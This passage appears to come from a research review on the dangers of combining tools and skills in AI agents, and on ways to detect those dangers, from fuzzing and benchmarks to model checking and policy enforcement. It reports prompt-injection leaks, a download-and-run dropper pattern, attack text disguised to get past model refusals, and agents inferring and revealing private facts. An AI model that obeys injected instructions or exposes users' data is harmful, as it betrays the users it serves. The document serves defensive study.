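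The chain that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool that creates named folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues think a model is harder to lead from one tool to the next when the tools have little to do with each other. If so, counting dangerous combinations only by what the tools can do overstates the danger from combinations of loosely related tools, and the sets of tools that people install for a single job deserve more attention.

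How many combinations a system blocks can depend as much on how strict its policy is as on the tools. In *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 security policies covering 32 tools and counted how many pairs and triples of these policies their system would block. By default, every tool in a session must have clearance for the most sensitive data that any of them handles, and the system blocks 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. Without this rule, and with the others unchanged, it blocks 42.5% and 60.5%. These percentages mainly describe how cautious the rules are, because a blocked pair isn't necessarily dangerous.

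### Flaws confirmed by fuzzing

Fuzzing is a way of testing software by feeding it many altered inputs until one of them makes it misbehave. Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, applied it to 20 popular open-source agent programs with 998 tools between them. Their system works in four steps:

1. It reads the tools' source code to find those where an input can reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command. There were 199.
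2. It works backwards to find other tools whose output could supply that input, which gave 2,388 possible chains.
3. It writes a prompt for each chain and repairs it until the agent, running on GPT-5.1, follows the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
4. It inserts attack text, disguises the text if the model refuses, and checks whether the dangerous operation took place.

Of the 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, found in 19 of the 20 programs, 302 (82.7%) needed several tools. In a typical case, the agent searches the web for a software patch, downloads it, saves it to a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable when a user has asked for a bug fix, but together they let a stranger's code run on the user's machine.

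Schneider and colleagues cite the 302 as a sign that combining tools is a frequent cause of vulnerabilities. It is good evidence that testing one tool at a time would miss most of these attacks, but weaker evidence that most of the harms arise only when tools are combined. If a tool runs whatever text it receives as a command, removing the tool that fetched the text prevents the attack only if the attacker can't supply the text another way. In 225 of the 365 cases the attacker was the user, who may be able to type it in. The first remedy that Wu and colleagues recommend is also a change to one tool, making the dangerous tool accept only a fixed form of command.

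The number of flaws also depends on what counts as a separate flaw. Only 199 tools contained a dangerous operation, so some of them must account for more than one of the 365 flaws.

A flaw counts as confirmed if a persistent attacker can trigger it, even if it doesn't show up in ordinary use. In a sample of 100 of the vulnerabilities, the original attack text worked in 18.2% of attempts. After the system disguised the text, for example by encoding it or splitting it up, the rate rose to 88.6%.

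### Which models take the harmful action

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would act on the dropper pattern. They gave each model the text of two skills that together complete the pattern and asked it directly to download and run a program. They used three pairs of skills, with three runs for each. For the Claude models, they recorded the tool calls the model issued. The other models had no tools, so they judged those models' written replies.

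| Model | Evidence | Download and run | Download only | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tool calls | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tool calls | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tool calls | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | Written replies | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | Written replies | 8 | 0 | 1 |
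| GLM-5.1 | Written replies | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Written replies | 1 | 1 | 7 |

In a larger test on 13 pairs, Haiku 4.5 issued the download command in all 39 runs and then ran the program in 36 of them. These models have successors, so the table doesn't show how current models would behave.

How often a model makes harmful tool calls also depends on how researchers present the skills. In an earlier test, Wang and colleagues gave models short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills, and mixed direct, indirect and injected requests for three kinds of harm. Sonnet 4.6 made harmful tool calls in 10 of 27 runs, the most of any model, compared with 4 for Haiku 4.5 and 3 for the older Opus 4. When given the text of real skills, Sonnet 4.6 made no such calls in 80 runs. A ranking of models from a single test is therefore unreliable.

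The control experiment kept the request the same and changed only the skills in the prompt. Its results affect how to interpret all these trials. The full results come from three runs on each of the six models without tools.

| Skills in the prompt | Runs in which the model complied, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| First skill of the dropper pair | 12 |
| Second skill of the dropper pair | 11 |
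| Two unrelated skills | 12 |
| Both skills of the dropper pair | 11 |

The dangerous pair of skills had no more effect than an unrelated pair. Models that complied were responding to an explicit request and didn't need any skills to do so. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it. The 4.05% figure therefore measures capability, and the trials measure behavior.

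However, the experiment supports only part of that conclusion. It covers only blunt requests, where combining tools adds little. A combination could matter much more when the user asks for something innocent, as in the lookup-and-change cases of Xie and colleagues. The control also left out the Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, which had complied every time.

A model's written replies may not reliably predict what it does once it has tools. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models identical prompts and rules in a simulated financial system, first as chatbots that could only write and then as agents with working tools. Models that followed every rule as chatbots broke the rules far more often as agents.

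When the instructions come from an attacker, the results again depend heavily on the model. Zhao and colleagues tested one chain of tools (a web reader, a file reader and an email tool) with several models in five host programs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the data in 53 of 75 attempts, and DeepSeek R1 in 45 of 60.

GPT-4.1 leaked data in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but in only 3 of 60 attempts across the other four host programs. This contradicts the researchers' claim that a given model behaved similarly in every host.

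### Isolating the effect of a combination

*Unsafe Only in Combination*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, describes CCL-Bench, a method for comparing a combination of capabilities with every smaller combination within it. It takes tasks from existing security benchmarks and makes versions of each that differ only in the agent's capabilities. For a leak by prompt injection, the capabilities are again reading untrusted text (w), reading private data (p) and sending messages out (m). Switching each one on or off gives eight versions of a task.

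Let R be the share of runs in which the attack succeeds with a given set of capabilities on. The usual statistical measure of a three-way interaction is

I = R(w,p,m) − R(w,p) − R(w,m) − R(p,m) + R(w) + R(p) + R(m) − R(none)

Suppose the attack succeeds at these invented rates:

| Capabilities switched on | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| w | 2% |
| p | 1% |
| m | 2% |
| w and p | 3% |
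| w and m | 5% |
| p and m | 2% |
| w, p and m | 30% |

Then I = 30 − 3 − 5 − 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 − 1 = 24 percentage points.

Predicting the last row from the others gives the same answer. The starting rate is 1%. Alone, w adds one point, p adds none and m adds one. In pairs, w and p add one point beyond their separate effects, w and m add two, and p and m add none. The predicted rate for all three together is therefore 1 + 2 + 3 = 6%. The observed rate is 30%, and the remaining 24 points appear only when all three capabilities are present. A positive result like this is called superadditive.

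The measure combines eight estimates, and the errors in all of them add up. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of the 24 points would be about six points. The measure can also be misleading when a smaller set is already dangerous. Suppose the agent always leaks the data when it has both p and m, but never with any other pair or a single capability. The rate for all three is then also 100%, and I is zero because adding the third capability to p and m makes nothing worse. Anyone who uses the formula to search for dangerous sets should therefore look at the eight rates as well.

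*Unsafe Only in Combination* also presents CapSplit-IB, a shield that keeps a weighted list of unsafe capability combinations. When a tool call would complete one, the shield looks for the least disruptive change to the call that removes the danger. Across three benchmarks, including tasks held back for testing, it cut the attack success rate from 27.03% to 1.18%.

This large reduction suggests that attacks in these benchmarks mostly depend on combinations developers can list in advance. About one attack in 85 still succeeds, which may be too many if an attacker can try repeatedly. The result also doesn't show how the shield would perform against a combination missing from its list.

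### Newer tests with matched controls

Some agents revise their own hosts as they gain experience, for instance by saving notes to memory, rewriting their prompts or adding skills and tools. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether two such updates can be safe separately but unsafe together in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (September 2026). In their example, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the stored bank accounts, and another adds a new account to the agent's memory. With both updates, Bob can use the new account.

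For each task, the researchers ran the agent in four versions: with neither update, with each alone and with both. They kept a pair for analysis only if the agent stayed safe and useful in the first three. They counted a failure if the version with both updates broke a safety rule and the record of tool calls and their effects showed that the two updates together were responsible. For sets of three updates, they ran all eight versions and required the seven without the full set to be safe. Each failure in a set of three therefore enters the interaction formula as seven zeros and a one, so I equals 1.

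| Benchmark | Pairs safe separately | Unsafe together | Triples with every smaller set safe | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | not tested | not tested |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

Because no attacker took part and nobody asked for anything harmful, these results are better evidence than the trials by Wang and colleagues that a combination can itself change what an agent does. They also confirm that pairwise testing misses some harms in practice, since 18 triples failed after all their pairs had passed.

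The frequency of this is much less certain. The rate on AgentDojo is about nine times that on Agent Security Bench, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of tasks. Agent Security Bench covers many kinds of work, while the AgentDojo tasks all involve one bank, so the updates are more likely to affect the same thing. All the tests used a single model, Qwen3-32B. The updates also included changes to memory and prompts, so not all the failures came from combining tools.

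A month later, *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) reported on attacks that pass from one skill to another through saved files. A tampered skill puts extra instructions, restricted data or false evidence into a file such as a spreadsheet or database, and another skill uses the file in a later session. The complete attack succeeded in 44.2% to 79.4% of cases, depending on the category. Because one of the skills is malicious from the start, these rates measure what can happen after vetting has failed, not how often individually safe skills cause harm when combined.

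### Private facts inferred from several tools

An agent can also reveal something that none of its tools returned. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, call this Tools Orchestration Privacy Risk, or TOP-R. It has three conditions:

- The conclusion is sensitive, and the task doesn't require it.
- No single tool's output is enough to support it.
- The outputs of two or more tools together are enough.

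In one example, a user asks an agent to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a question about non-compete agreements. The agent infers that the user may be looking for a new job and mentions it in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

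To measure how often models do this, the researchers built 1,000 artificial cases. For each case, they split the evidence for a sensitive conclusion into two to five fragments and placed each fragment in the output of a different tool, next to information the task needed. A model chose from six tools, received their stored outputs and wrote an answer. On average, six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the conclusion in 88.6% of them.

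Leaks became more common as the number of necessary tools rose, from 78.7% with two tools to 93.4% with five. The models evidently combined the fragments easily, even though one might expect a conclusion spread over five outputs to be harder to piece together.

Models differed little in these tests, unlike in the trials with explicit requests. Leak rates ranged from 86.4% for GPT-5.4 to 90.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A likely reason is that a request to download and run a strange program looks dangerous, so a cautious model can refuse it. A request involving an expense report looks harmless, so to prevent a leak the model would have to notice that one sentence in an otherwise helpful answer reveals too much.

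Qiao and colleagues tried several remedies. Letting four of the models reason before answering lowered their leak rate from 89.4% to 81.4%, though the conclusion often appeared in the written reasoning too. Adding an instruction to include only what the task required lowered the rate to 69.8%. Extra training of Qwen3-32B reduced its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 cases. Removing a tool would prevent the leak more reliably, but in these cases it would also keep the agent from completing the task, since every necessary output contained something the user had asked for.

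The researchers designed every case so that a model could draw the sensitive conclusion, so, as they point out, the 88.6% doesn't estimate how often leaks happen in practice. The figure also includes any answer that states or clearly implies the conclusion, whoever will read it, although telling users something about themselves is usually less harmful than telling their manager.

### What the percentages are shares of

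These results can't be averaged or multiplied together, because each percentage is a share of something different.

| Study | What counts as one case | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, registry scan | Two skills that together have a forbidden set of capabilities | Pairs of skills that passed alone |
| Zhao and colleagues, survey | A tool that can supply one link of a leak | All tools surveyed |
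| Wu and colleagues | A flaw that needs several tools | All flaws that the system confirmed |
| Zhang and colleagues | A rule broken only with both updates | Pairs of updates that were safe and useful separately |
| Qiao and colleagues | An answer that reveals a private conclusion | Artificial tasks that made the conclusion possible |

Multiplying the share of skill pairs that are risky (4.05%) by the success rate on MCP chains (36% of 100 attempts), for example, would be wrong. The 4.05% covers every pair in a registry, including pairs that nobody would install together. The 36% comes from popular tools that researchers had connected on purpose, with hostile text already in place and no person approving the calls.

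Estimating real harm requires knowing, for the same group of users, how many have a dangerous combination installed, how often their agents take the harmful path, and how often that path ends in damage. The last two are a and q in Xie and colleagues' path-risk formula, and experiments can estimate them for a chosen task. The first requires data on which tools people have installed together, which none of these studies had.

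Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring how common dangerous combinations are, with install counts for the dropper pattern. The popular notes skill in their trials had 1,302 installs. They found registry statistics for 62 skills that complete the pattern with it, and those had 706 installs in total. Even if everyone who installed one of the 62 also had the notes skill, no more than 706 installations could contain any of these pairs. The true number is probably far smaller, since only five of the 62 skills had 50 installs or more.

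## Detecting dangerous combinations before deployment

Running an agent many times can show that a combination of tools is dangerous but not that it is safe, because the next run may take a path no earlier run took. Telephone engineers had the same problem with test calls, so some wrote mathematical descriptions of their features and had a computer search the descriptions for conflicts before customers used the features.

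### The formal definition of an interaction

Many of these searches use the formal test from the review by Calder and colleagues. Two features interact if each satisfies its intended property alone but the combined system does not satisfy both properties. In symbols, F1 ⊨ φ1 and F2 ⊨ φ2, but F1 + F2 ⊭ φ1 ∧ φ2, where ⊨ means "satisfies".

Properties of phone calls usually concern the order of events, so engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. □p means p is true now and at every later moment. ◇p means p is true now or at some later moment. p U q means q eventually becomes true, and p stays true until it does.

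A model checker is a program that tests such a formula against a model of the system. The model consists of the states the system can be in, such as "A's phone is ringing and B's is idle", and the steps that lead from one state to another. The checker begins at the starting state and follows every possible step from every state it reaches. If it finds a path that breaks the formula, it prints the path as a counterexample. If it runs out of new states without finding a counterexample, the formula is true of every path in the model, including paths that engineers might not think to test.

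Take the classic case in which A blocks outgoing calls to C, and B forwards all calls to C. The properties could be:

- φ1, for screening: □ ¬(A's call reaches C's line)
- φ2, for forwarding: □ (A dials B → ◇ A's call reaches C's line)

With only screening, the switch refuses the call when A dials C, and a call to B stays with B, so φ1 is true. With only forwarding, every call from A to B goes on to C, so φ2 is true, provided that A doesn't hang up first. With both features, the checker would find this path:

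1. A dials B.
2. The switch looks for B's number on A's list and doesn't find it.
3. The forwarding feature redirects the call to C.
4. The call reaches C's line.

The path breaks φ1, so the features interact. If an engineer makes the switch also check the forwarded number against A's list, φ1 becomes true again but φ2 becomes false. No design can satisfy both formulas while A is free to dial B, so someone has to weaken one of them, for example by not forwarding a call when the caller has blocked the new number.

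The result depends on how the engineer words φ1. If the formula required only that a call never goes through when A dials C's number, the combined system would satisfy it and the checker would report no interaction, although A could still end up talking to C. To catch the interaction, the formula has to describe the outcome the subscriber wants to avoid rather than what the feature does.

### Pairwise analysis with SPIN

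In *Automatic verification of any number of concurrent, communicating processes*, Calder and Miller (2002) applied the definition using SPIN, a widely used model checker. Their model treats each telephone user as a separate process that moves between states such as idle, dialling, calling and connected. The model leaves open which number a user dials, so SPIN tries them all.

They worked in two stages. They first checked that each feature had its own property when no other feature was present, and then checked pairs of features for violations. For unconditional call forwarding, suppose user j forwards all calls to user k. The property is that if user i rings j, the system will attempt a connection between i and k before i hangs up. Their formula is

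□(p → (r U q))

where p means that i has dialled j and is calling, r means that the system is attempting a call from i to k, and q means that i's handset is down. Read literally, this is a little stronger than the sentence, because the attempt has to begin at once and continue until i hangs up. SPIN checks only the formula, so a person has to compare it with the sentence.

In one test, user 1 forwarded calls to user 2, and user 2 forwarded calls to user 0. The property required that when user 0 called user 1, the system would try to reach user 2. SPIN found a counterexample in which the call came back to user 0. Each forwarding setting is sensible by itself, and both come from the same feature, so a pairwise check has to include each feature paired with itself.

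A result for three or four phones doesn't automatically hold for a whole network. Miller and Calder, in *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems*, note that no algorithm can settle such questions for every system with an arbitrary number of components. For their telephone model, however, they could do so by modelling a few phones exactly and replacing all the others with a single stand-in. Wherever a modelled phone would read a message from one of the others, the model checker SPIN tries every possible message. A property that holds in every case is true whatever the other phones do and however many there are.

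The stand-in also made the check cheaper than adding a real phone. These are the 2002 figures for the forwarding property with a single feature, on a workstation with 450 MHz processors:

| Model | States stored | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three phones | about 7,000 | 2.8 seconds |
| Four phones | about 420,000 | 80 seconds |
| Three phones and the stand-in | about 80,000 | 17.5 seconds |

Five exactly modelled phones were always enough to check two features against Calder and Miller's set of properties. At first, the phones represented by the stand-in could not have features. Miller and Calder later allowed them any feature whose code has a form that passes a test. Call forwarding passes, but "return when free" fails because its actions sometimes depend on the phone that has it and sometimes on the phone at the other end.

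The same method suits an agent. An engineer can model the tools exactly and replace the language model with a stand-in that can request any call, so nobody has to predict what the language model will do.

Calder and Miller's larger case study, *Feature interaction detection by pairwise analysis of LTL properties* (2006), reports that the number of states and the number of cases to check grew quickly. They kept the work manageable by shrinking the models, using symmetry to apply one result to many cases, and running the checks from scripts.

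Exhaustive checks of this kind were rare. Calder and colleagues list ten methods that compare features' behaviour with stated properties, and only one used full model checking. The rest relied on simulation, random tests or restricted searches, or had no automated reasoning. Gerard Holzmann and Margaret Smith used the model checker SPIN on an industrial scale to verify parts of Lucent's PathStar, a commercial telephone server.

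### The detection contests of 1998 and 2000

The feature interaction workshops held two contests to compare detection methods on the same features. The 1998 contest required entrants to use automated tools and to work on the features' requirements, before anyone had written code, according to *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* (2000).

*Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes a contest in which six entrants looked for interactions between telephone features. The organisers published ten features in February 1998 and gave entrants until 15 July to analyse them. Entrants then received two more features and had until 1 August to check them against each other and the original ten. The first ten features made 45 pairs, and the two additions made 21 more. The second phase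 resembled a telephone company's usual task of fitting a new feature into an existing set.

The journal issue that published the 1998 features also contained several detection methods, according to its contents list on the bibliography site researchr. One method tested features by running them, and another described them in the specification language LOTOS. Robert Hall's method separated what a feature adds from the basic service it assumes. Calder and colleagues consider this a notable advance because it let Hall rule out many false alarms, in which what one feature added merely differed from the basic service another assumed.

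The Second Feature Interaction Contest gave entrants five months, from August 1999 to January 2000, to analyse the original features, and two weeks for Call Transfer and Group Ringing. Call Transfer lets a subscriber put someone on hold, ring a third person and connect the two. A can therefore also end up talking to C if B transfers A's call after A's screening list has let it through. The organisers also encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features, which testing features in pairs would miss.

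The organisers of the Second Feature Interaction Contest scored each tool on how many of the features its language could express and how many valid interactions it found. These are reasonable ways to rank tools, but they can't account for interactions that every tool missed. The organisers hoped the contest would produce a catalogue of interactions, so they presumably had no complete list to mark the entries against. The scores also can't show how much the tools' findings overlapped. Two entrants with 20 valid interactions each would get the same mark for them whether they had found the same 20 or 40 different ones.

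*Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) summarises several entries to the 2000 contest. The later review by Calder and colleagues counts the two contests among the field's successes because entrants found interactions that nobody had expected. Three of the review's four authors had helped to organise the second contest, but the claim is modest. The results show that automated tools could find conflicts that people had overlooked, even among a dozen features that experts had carefully chosen and described.

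### From possible losses to requirements

An agent tool's purpose gives less indication of which property to check than a telephone feature's purpose does. For example, an email tool is working properly even when it sends the title of a medical appointment to the user's colleagues. The property that fails belongs to the whole agent, and someone has to identify it.

Doshi and colleagues do this for their calendar agent, which reveals an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease while moving a work meeting. They use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method from industries such as aviation. STPA looks for harm that arises from interactions between parts, including cases in which no part has failed. The researchers adapt it to agents as follows:

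1. List the people whom the agent affects. The user is one, and so are the other people invited to the user's meetings.
2. Write down what each of them values. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value being told about changes in good time.
3. Turn each value into a loss. The user could lose private information, and the attendees could learn of a change too late.
4. Find behaviour that would cause the loss, such as putting private information in an email.
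5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each.

Under the privacy requirement, emails about an event must contain only essential details, such as the time, place and title, and leave out private information, such as the user's personal reasons for a change, unless the user explicitly allows it. Under the notification requirement, the agent must promptly tell all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

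A computer can't check words such as "promptly" or "personal reasons", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification:

- Privacy: all details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. Every email must leave out whatever is private to its recipient, though the user may confirm how private a detail is.
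- Notification: one email to every attendee must directly follow each call to the tool that updates events.

The privacy specification limits where information may flow, and the notification specification is a rule written in temporal logic. In the example, the colleagues aren't attending the medical appointment, so its title must be kept private from them. The same applies to a sentence such as "I have a hospital visit then", because the agent derived it from the title.

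The rule about derived information may be too strict. The agent moved the meeting to 3 p.m. because the appointment was at noon, so the new time also derives from private information. Read literally, the specification forbids the agent from telling Bob the new time, even though that is its job. A developer would need to require the user's approval each time or make a standing exception for new meeting times. The exception seems reasonable, but it still lets Bob infer that something else came up at noon.

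The formula for the notification rule also has to allow an uninterrupted series of emails after the update, because the email tool sends to one address at a time. If a meeting has three attendees, only one of the three emails can come directly after the update. Small differences like this are easy to miss in English, but whoever writes the formula has to settle them.

### Four levels of enforcement

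Doshi and colleagues propose that a program outside the agent intercept every tool call and apply the specifications before the call runs. The agent then can't get round a rule by ignoring it. Each rule belongs to one of four levels:

| Level | What it does | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a call automatically | Private event details can't go into an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a call | After an update, the agent must email each attendee once |
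| Allowlist | Permits a call without asking the user | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user to decide | The user must approve an email that might contain private information |

The levels let a developer choose how much freedom to give the agent. A cautious developer could block every email once the agent has listed the user's events. A more flexible design would hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. A developer who accepts some risk could allow emails that follow an approved template, or require confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. Doshi and colleagues want to save such requests for decisions that could cause an actual loss, because people who get too many warnings start to ignore them.

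The developer also has to decide which level has priority. The first email after an update is on the allowlist because the update makes it necessary, but its contents may still be private. If the allowlist overrode the blocklist, the email that the notification rule requires would leak the medical appointment.

### Labels for the Model Context Protocol

The program that intercepts calls needs to know which data are private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP offers only a few optional hints about tools and advises developers not to trust them. They propose that every MCP server supply labels of at least these kinds:

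- what the tool can do, such as read, write or execute;
- whether the data it handles are confidential;
- whether its output is verified or untrusted.

Each label consists of a name and a value. An event title might have the label "confidentiality: private", and an email tool the label "capabilities: external_write". A rule can then block anything private from reaching any tool that writes to the outside, including tools the rule's author didn't know about. If a server can't determine whether some text contains personal information, it can set the label's value to "unsure", and the rule can send the question to the user.

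### The search for counterexamples

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a model written in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. The model contains the agent's steps, the tools it calls and the labeled messages between them. A condition called "private_leak" is true if private data reach a tool that isn't authorized to receive them. The model represents safeguards as steps required at certain points, such as user confirmation before data go to an untrusted destination.

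Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen limit. It quickly found sequences that broke the specifications when the safeguards were absent, including one that emailed private data, but found none when they were in place. The researchers also checked that useful sequences remained possible, such as creating an event, moving it and emailing the participants without a leak. This check is essential because a policy that blocks every tool call would also prevent every leak.

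The result covers a model of one small agent with three tools, and the analyser only examines sequences of calls up to a set length. A low limit is probably enough to find the leak, since the agent only has to list the events and send an email. A broken notification rule could require a longer sequence to show up if a meeting has many attendees. The test didn't use a language model. When Doshi and colleagues published the study, they still planned to build the program that intercepts calls and to try the method on a wider range of tools.

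### A complete list of forbidden outcomes

A proof like this rules out only the outcomes that someone has written down. Doshi and colleagues mention that the calendar agent might delete an important event or move a high-priority meeting, but neither specification prevents these actions. An agent could move the user's job interview to next month and promptly email the interviewer without violating either specification.

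Methods that look for general faults, such as deadlock, don't need a list of specific problems to check for. Bredereke (1996) points out in *Detection of feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification* that they require only a description of the system. But they can miss harms such as an agent emailing a medical secret, which can happen without any such fault.

The list of safety requirements needs to contain harmful outcomes rather than the combinations of tools that lead to them. For example, the requirement "Private details never reach someone who isn't attending" covers every route to a leak within the model. A calendar agent can cause only a limited number of harmful outcomes, and a development team could discuss them all in an afternoon. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to agents with one job because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements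 for a general-purpose agent. Listing outcomes therefore helps less with a coding agent like the one that published the API key, whose users may ask it for almost anything.

### Truthful labels

The developer who writes a tool would also write its labels, so a malicious developer could put the label "read-only" on a tool that sends data to a stranger. An honest developer could also mislabel a tool by accident. For example, a tool that fetches web pages appears only to read, but an agent can put a secret into the web address it requests, and the site's owner can then read the secret.

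Doshi and colleagues expect that companies can trust the labels on their own tools. For outside tools, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring someone to certify the labels first, and they hope it will eventually be possible to check some labels against a tool's code. Labels that describe what a tool can do are easier to secure because the host can enforce them. If the host runs a "read-only" tool without network access or permission to change files, a mislabeled tool will fail instead of leaking data.

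Confidentiality labels are harder to assign because they depend on the data. A calendar server can't reliably detect which appointments are embarrassing. The privacy specification mostly avoids this problem by treating every event as private from anyone not attending it, but this means asking the user more questions. Declaring labels is better than guessing them from code and documentation, which produced unreliable labels in Wang and colleagues' scanner.

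### An accurate model of each tool

Calder and colleagues warn that formal results apply to a model of the system, and are useful only if engineers can relate them to the working system. If the model leaves out detail, it is unclear what a feature leaves unchanged, but too much detail can produce false alarms.

For a time, Anthropic's git server didn't enforce its own limit to one repository. An engineer would naturally have modelled the server as a tool that stays inside that repository, and a safety proof based on that model would have been mathematically correct but would have provided no protection.

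Engineers can guard against tools that do more than their documentation says by modelling what each tool's permissions allow. They would treat a git server, for example, as a program that can read and change anything its user account can reach. A proof that the combination of tools is safe will then fail until the developer restricts the account. The operating system enforces that restriction even if the server has bugs. This method raises some false alarms about things the tool would never do.

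A proof also goes out of date when someone updates or adds a tool. For instance, the notification rule would not cover the tool that moves a meeting by deleting and recreating it. The developer has to revise the model and rerun the check. For a small system the check takes seconds or minutes, as it did for Calder and Miller's phones, but a person still has to notice that the new tool does the same job as the old one.

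### An agent that may make any call

These proofs are strong because they assume the agent may request any call in any order. One objection is that a real agent would never make most of those calls. A checker that covers all of them will flag almost any useful set of tools, since an agent that can read private files and send email could, in principle, email the files to a stranger. Developers who get such a warning for every product will soon ignore it.

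But a model restricted to likely calls would provide a much weaker guarantee, because an attacker's instructions or a new language model in the same host can change which calls are likely. Calder and Miller likewise didn't assume that telephone users would dial sensibly.

The complaint is much weaker when developers use a counterexample to repair the system instead of rejecting the tools. A counterexample contains the exact sequence of calls that leads to the harm, so the developer can block one of those calls or require the user to confirm it. In the calendar model, these rules removed the leaks and still let the agent reschedule a meeting and notify everyone invited.

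The model must also include every way the agent can act. If the host has an unrestricted command shell, the developer has to either remove it or model it as another tool, which will make most proofs fail. Removing it makes sense for a calendar agent, which doesn't need a shell.

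## What becomes harder as tools are added

Doshi and colleagues modelled a calendar agent with three tools. Schneider and colleagues tested their policies on a catalogue of 32 tools, 22 of which imitate those of a working coding agent. How much harder the larger set is to check depends on what the checker has to go through. People often quote a count of something other than what their method has to check.

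### Pairs, larger sets, sequences and states

| Quantity | Formula for n tools | 32 tools | 651 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 496 | 211,575 |
| Sets of three | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 4,960 | 45,770,725 |
| Ordered chains of six calls | n⁶ | about 1.07 billion | about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Sets of two or more, of any size | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | about 4.29 billion | about 10¹⁹⁶ |

Each of the 651 skills passed Wang and colleagues' scanner on its own. The number of chains includes those that call the same tool more than once. It doesn't account for the different arguments each call could take, which would make it far larger.

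If one test run takes a minute, testing every pair of 32 tools takes about eight hours, and every set of three about three and a half days. Testing every chain of six calls would take about 2,000 years. Adding a 33rd tool adds 32 pairs, 496 sets of three and about 218 million six-call chains, and doubles the total number of possible tool sets. These figures count the combinations to check, most of which may be harmless.

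A model checker must also handle a fourth quantity, the number of states. A state is a complete description of everything the tools could have changed. Suppose each file in a folder can be missing, be harmless or contain a secret key. Ten files then have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states, and 20 files have about 3.5 billion. Engineers call this growth state explosion. In Calder and Miller's telephone model, adding a fourth phone multiplied the number of stored states by about 60. An agent with only three tools can have the same problem if those tools work on enough files.

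### One check for every smaller set

The closure algorithm avoids state explosion by keeping a single list of everything the agent could obtain and only adding to it. With 32 yes-or-no facts, there are 4.3 billion possible combinations, but the list can grow at most 32 times.

This works as long as gaining one capability never removes another, which is also the condition for Spera's subset rule. If one closure computation on all 32 tools finds no forbidden outcome, the same result holds for every subset of them. It also holds for every sequence of calls, however long, provided that the rules are complete.

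Wang and colleagues propose a simple check that runs when a user installs a skill. It merges the capability labels of all installed skills and compares the result with ten forbidden patterns, which takes less than a millisecond. If the new skill completes a pattern rated critical, the check blocks the skill. For other patterns, it warns the user. A second mode compares the new skill with each installed skill separately to show which pair is responsible. This mode would miss a pattern that requires three skills, but the merged check would catch it.

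The merged check reports a pattern only if the installed skills did not already complete it. A user who has accepted a warning about reading files and sending them over the network will therefore get no warning about that pattern when installing another skill that could do the same.

A large collection of skills will rarely pass the scanner. Ten skills picked at random from the 651 form 45 pairs, and the scanner would flag ten of them on average. If 4.05% of pairs are risky, as the researchers estimate, about two of the 45 would be real risks. Twenty skills form 190 pairs, of which the scanner would flag about 42. Users don't choose skills at random, but anyone with a large collection will probably get a warning and want to know what to remove.

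### Finding what to remove

One can easily find a single minimal unsafe set by removing each tool from the full set in turn and putting it back only if the remaining tools are safe. The tools left at the end are that set. For 32 tools, this takes 32 closure computations in addition to the one for the full set.

Finding every minimal unsafe set can be much harder, because there may be so many. No minimal unsafe set contains another, so Sperner's Lemma limits their number to 601,080,390 for 32 tools. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) uses this lemma for a different purpose. A sensible policy would produce far fewer sets, but if there are that many, no method can list them quickly.

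Spera suggests computing the list of minimal unsafe sets once and looking up each new combination in it. This seems unnecessary for a yes-or-no answer, since a fresh closure computation is already fast and the list goes out of date whenever someone adds a rule. The list is more useful for repairs, because a developer has to remove at least one tool from every minimal unsafe set to make a combination safe. Choosing the fewest tools to remove is called the hitting-set problem. It is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

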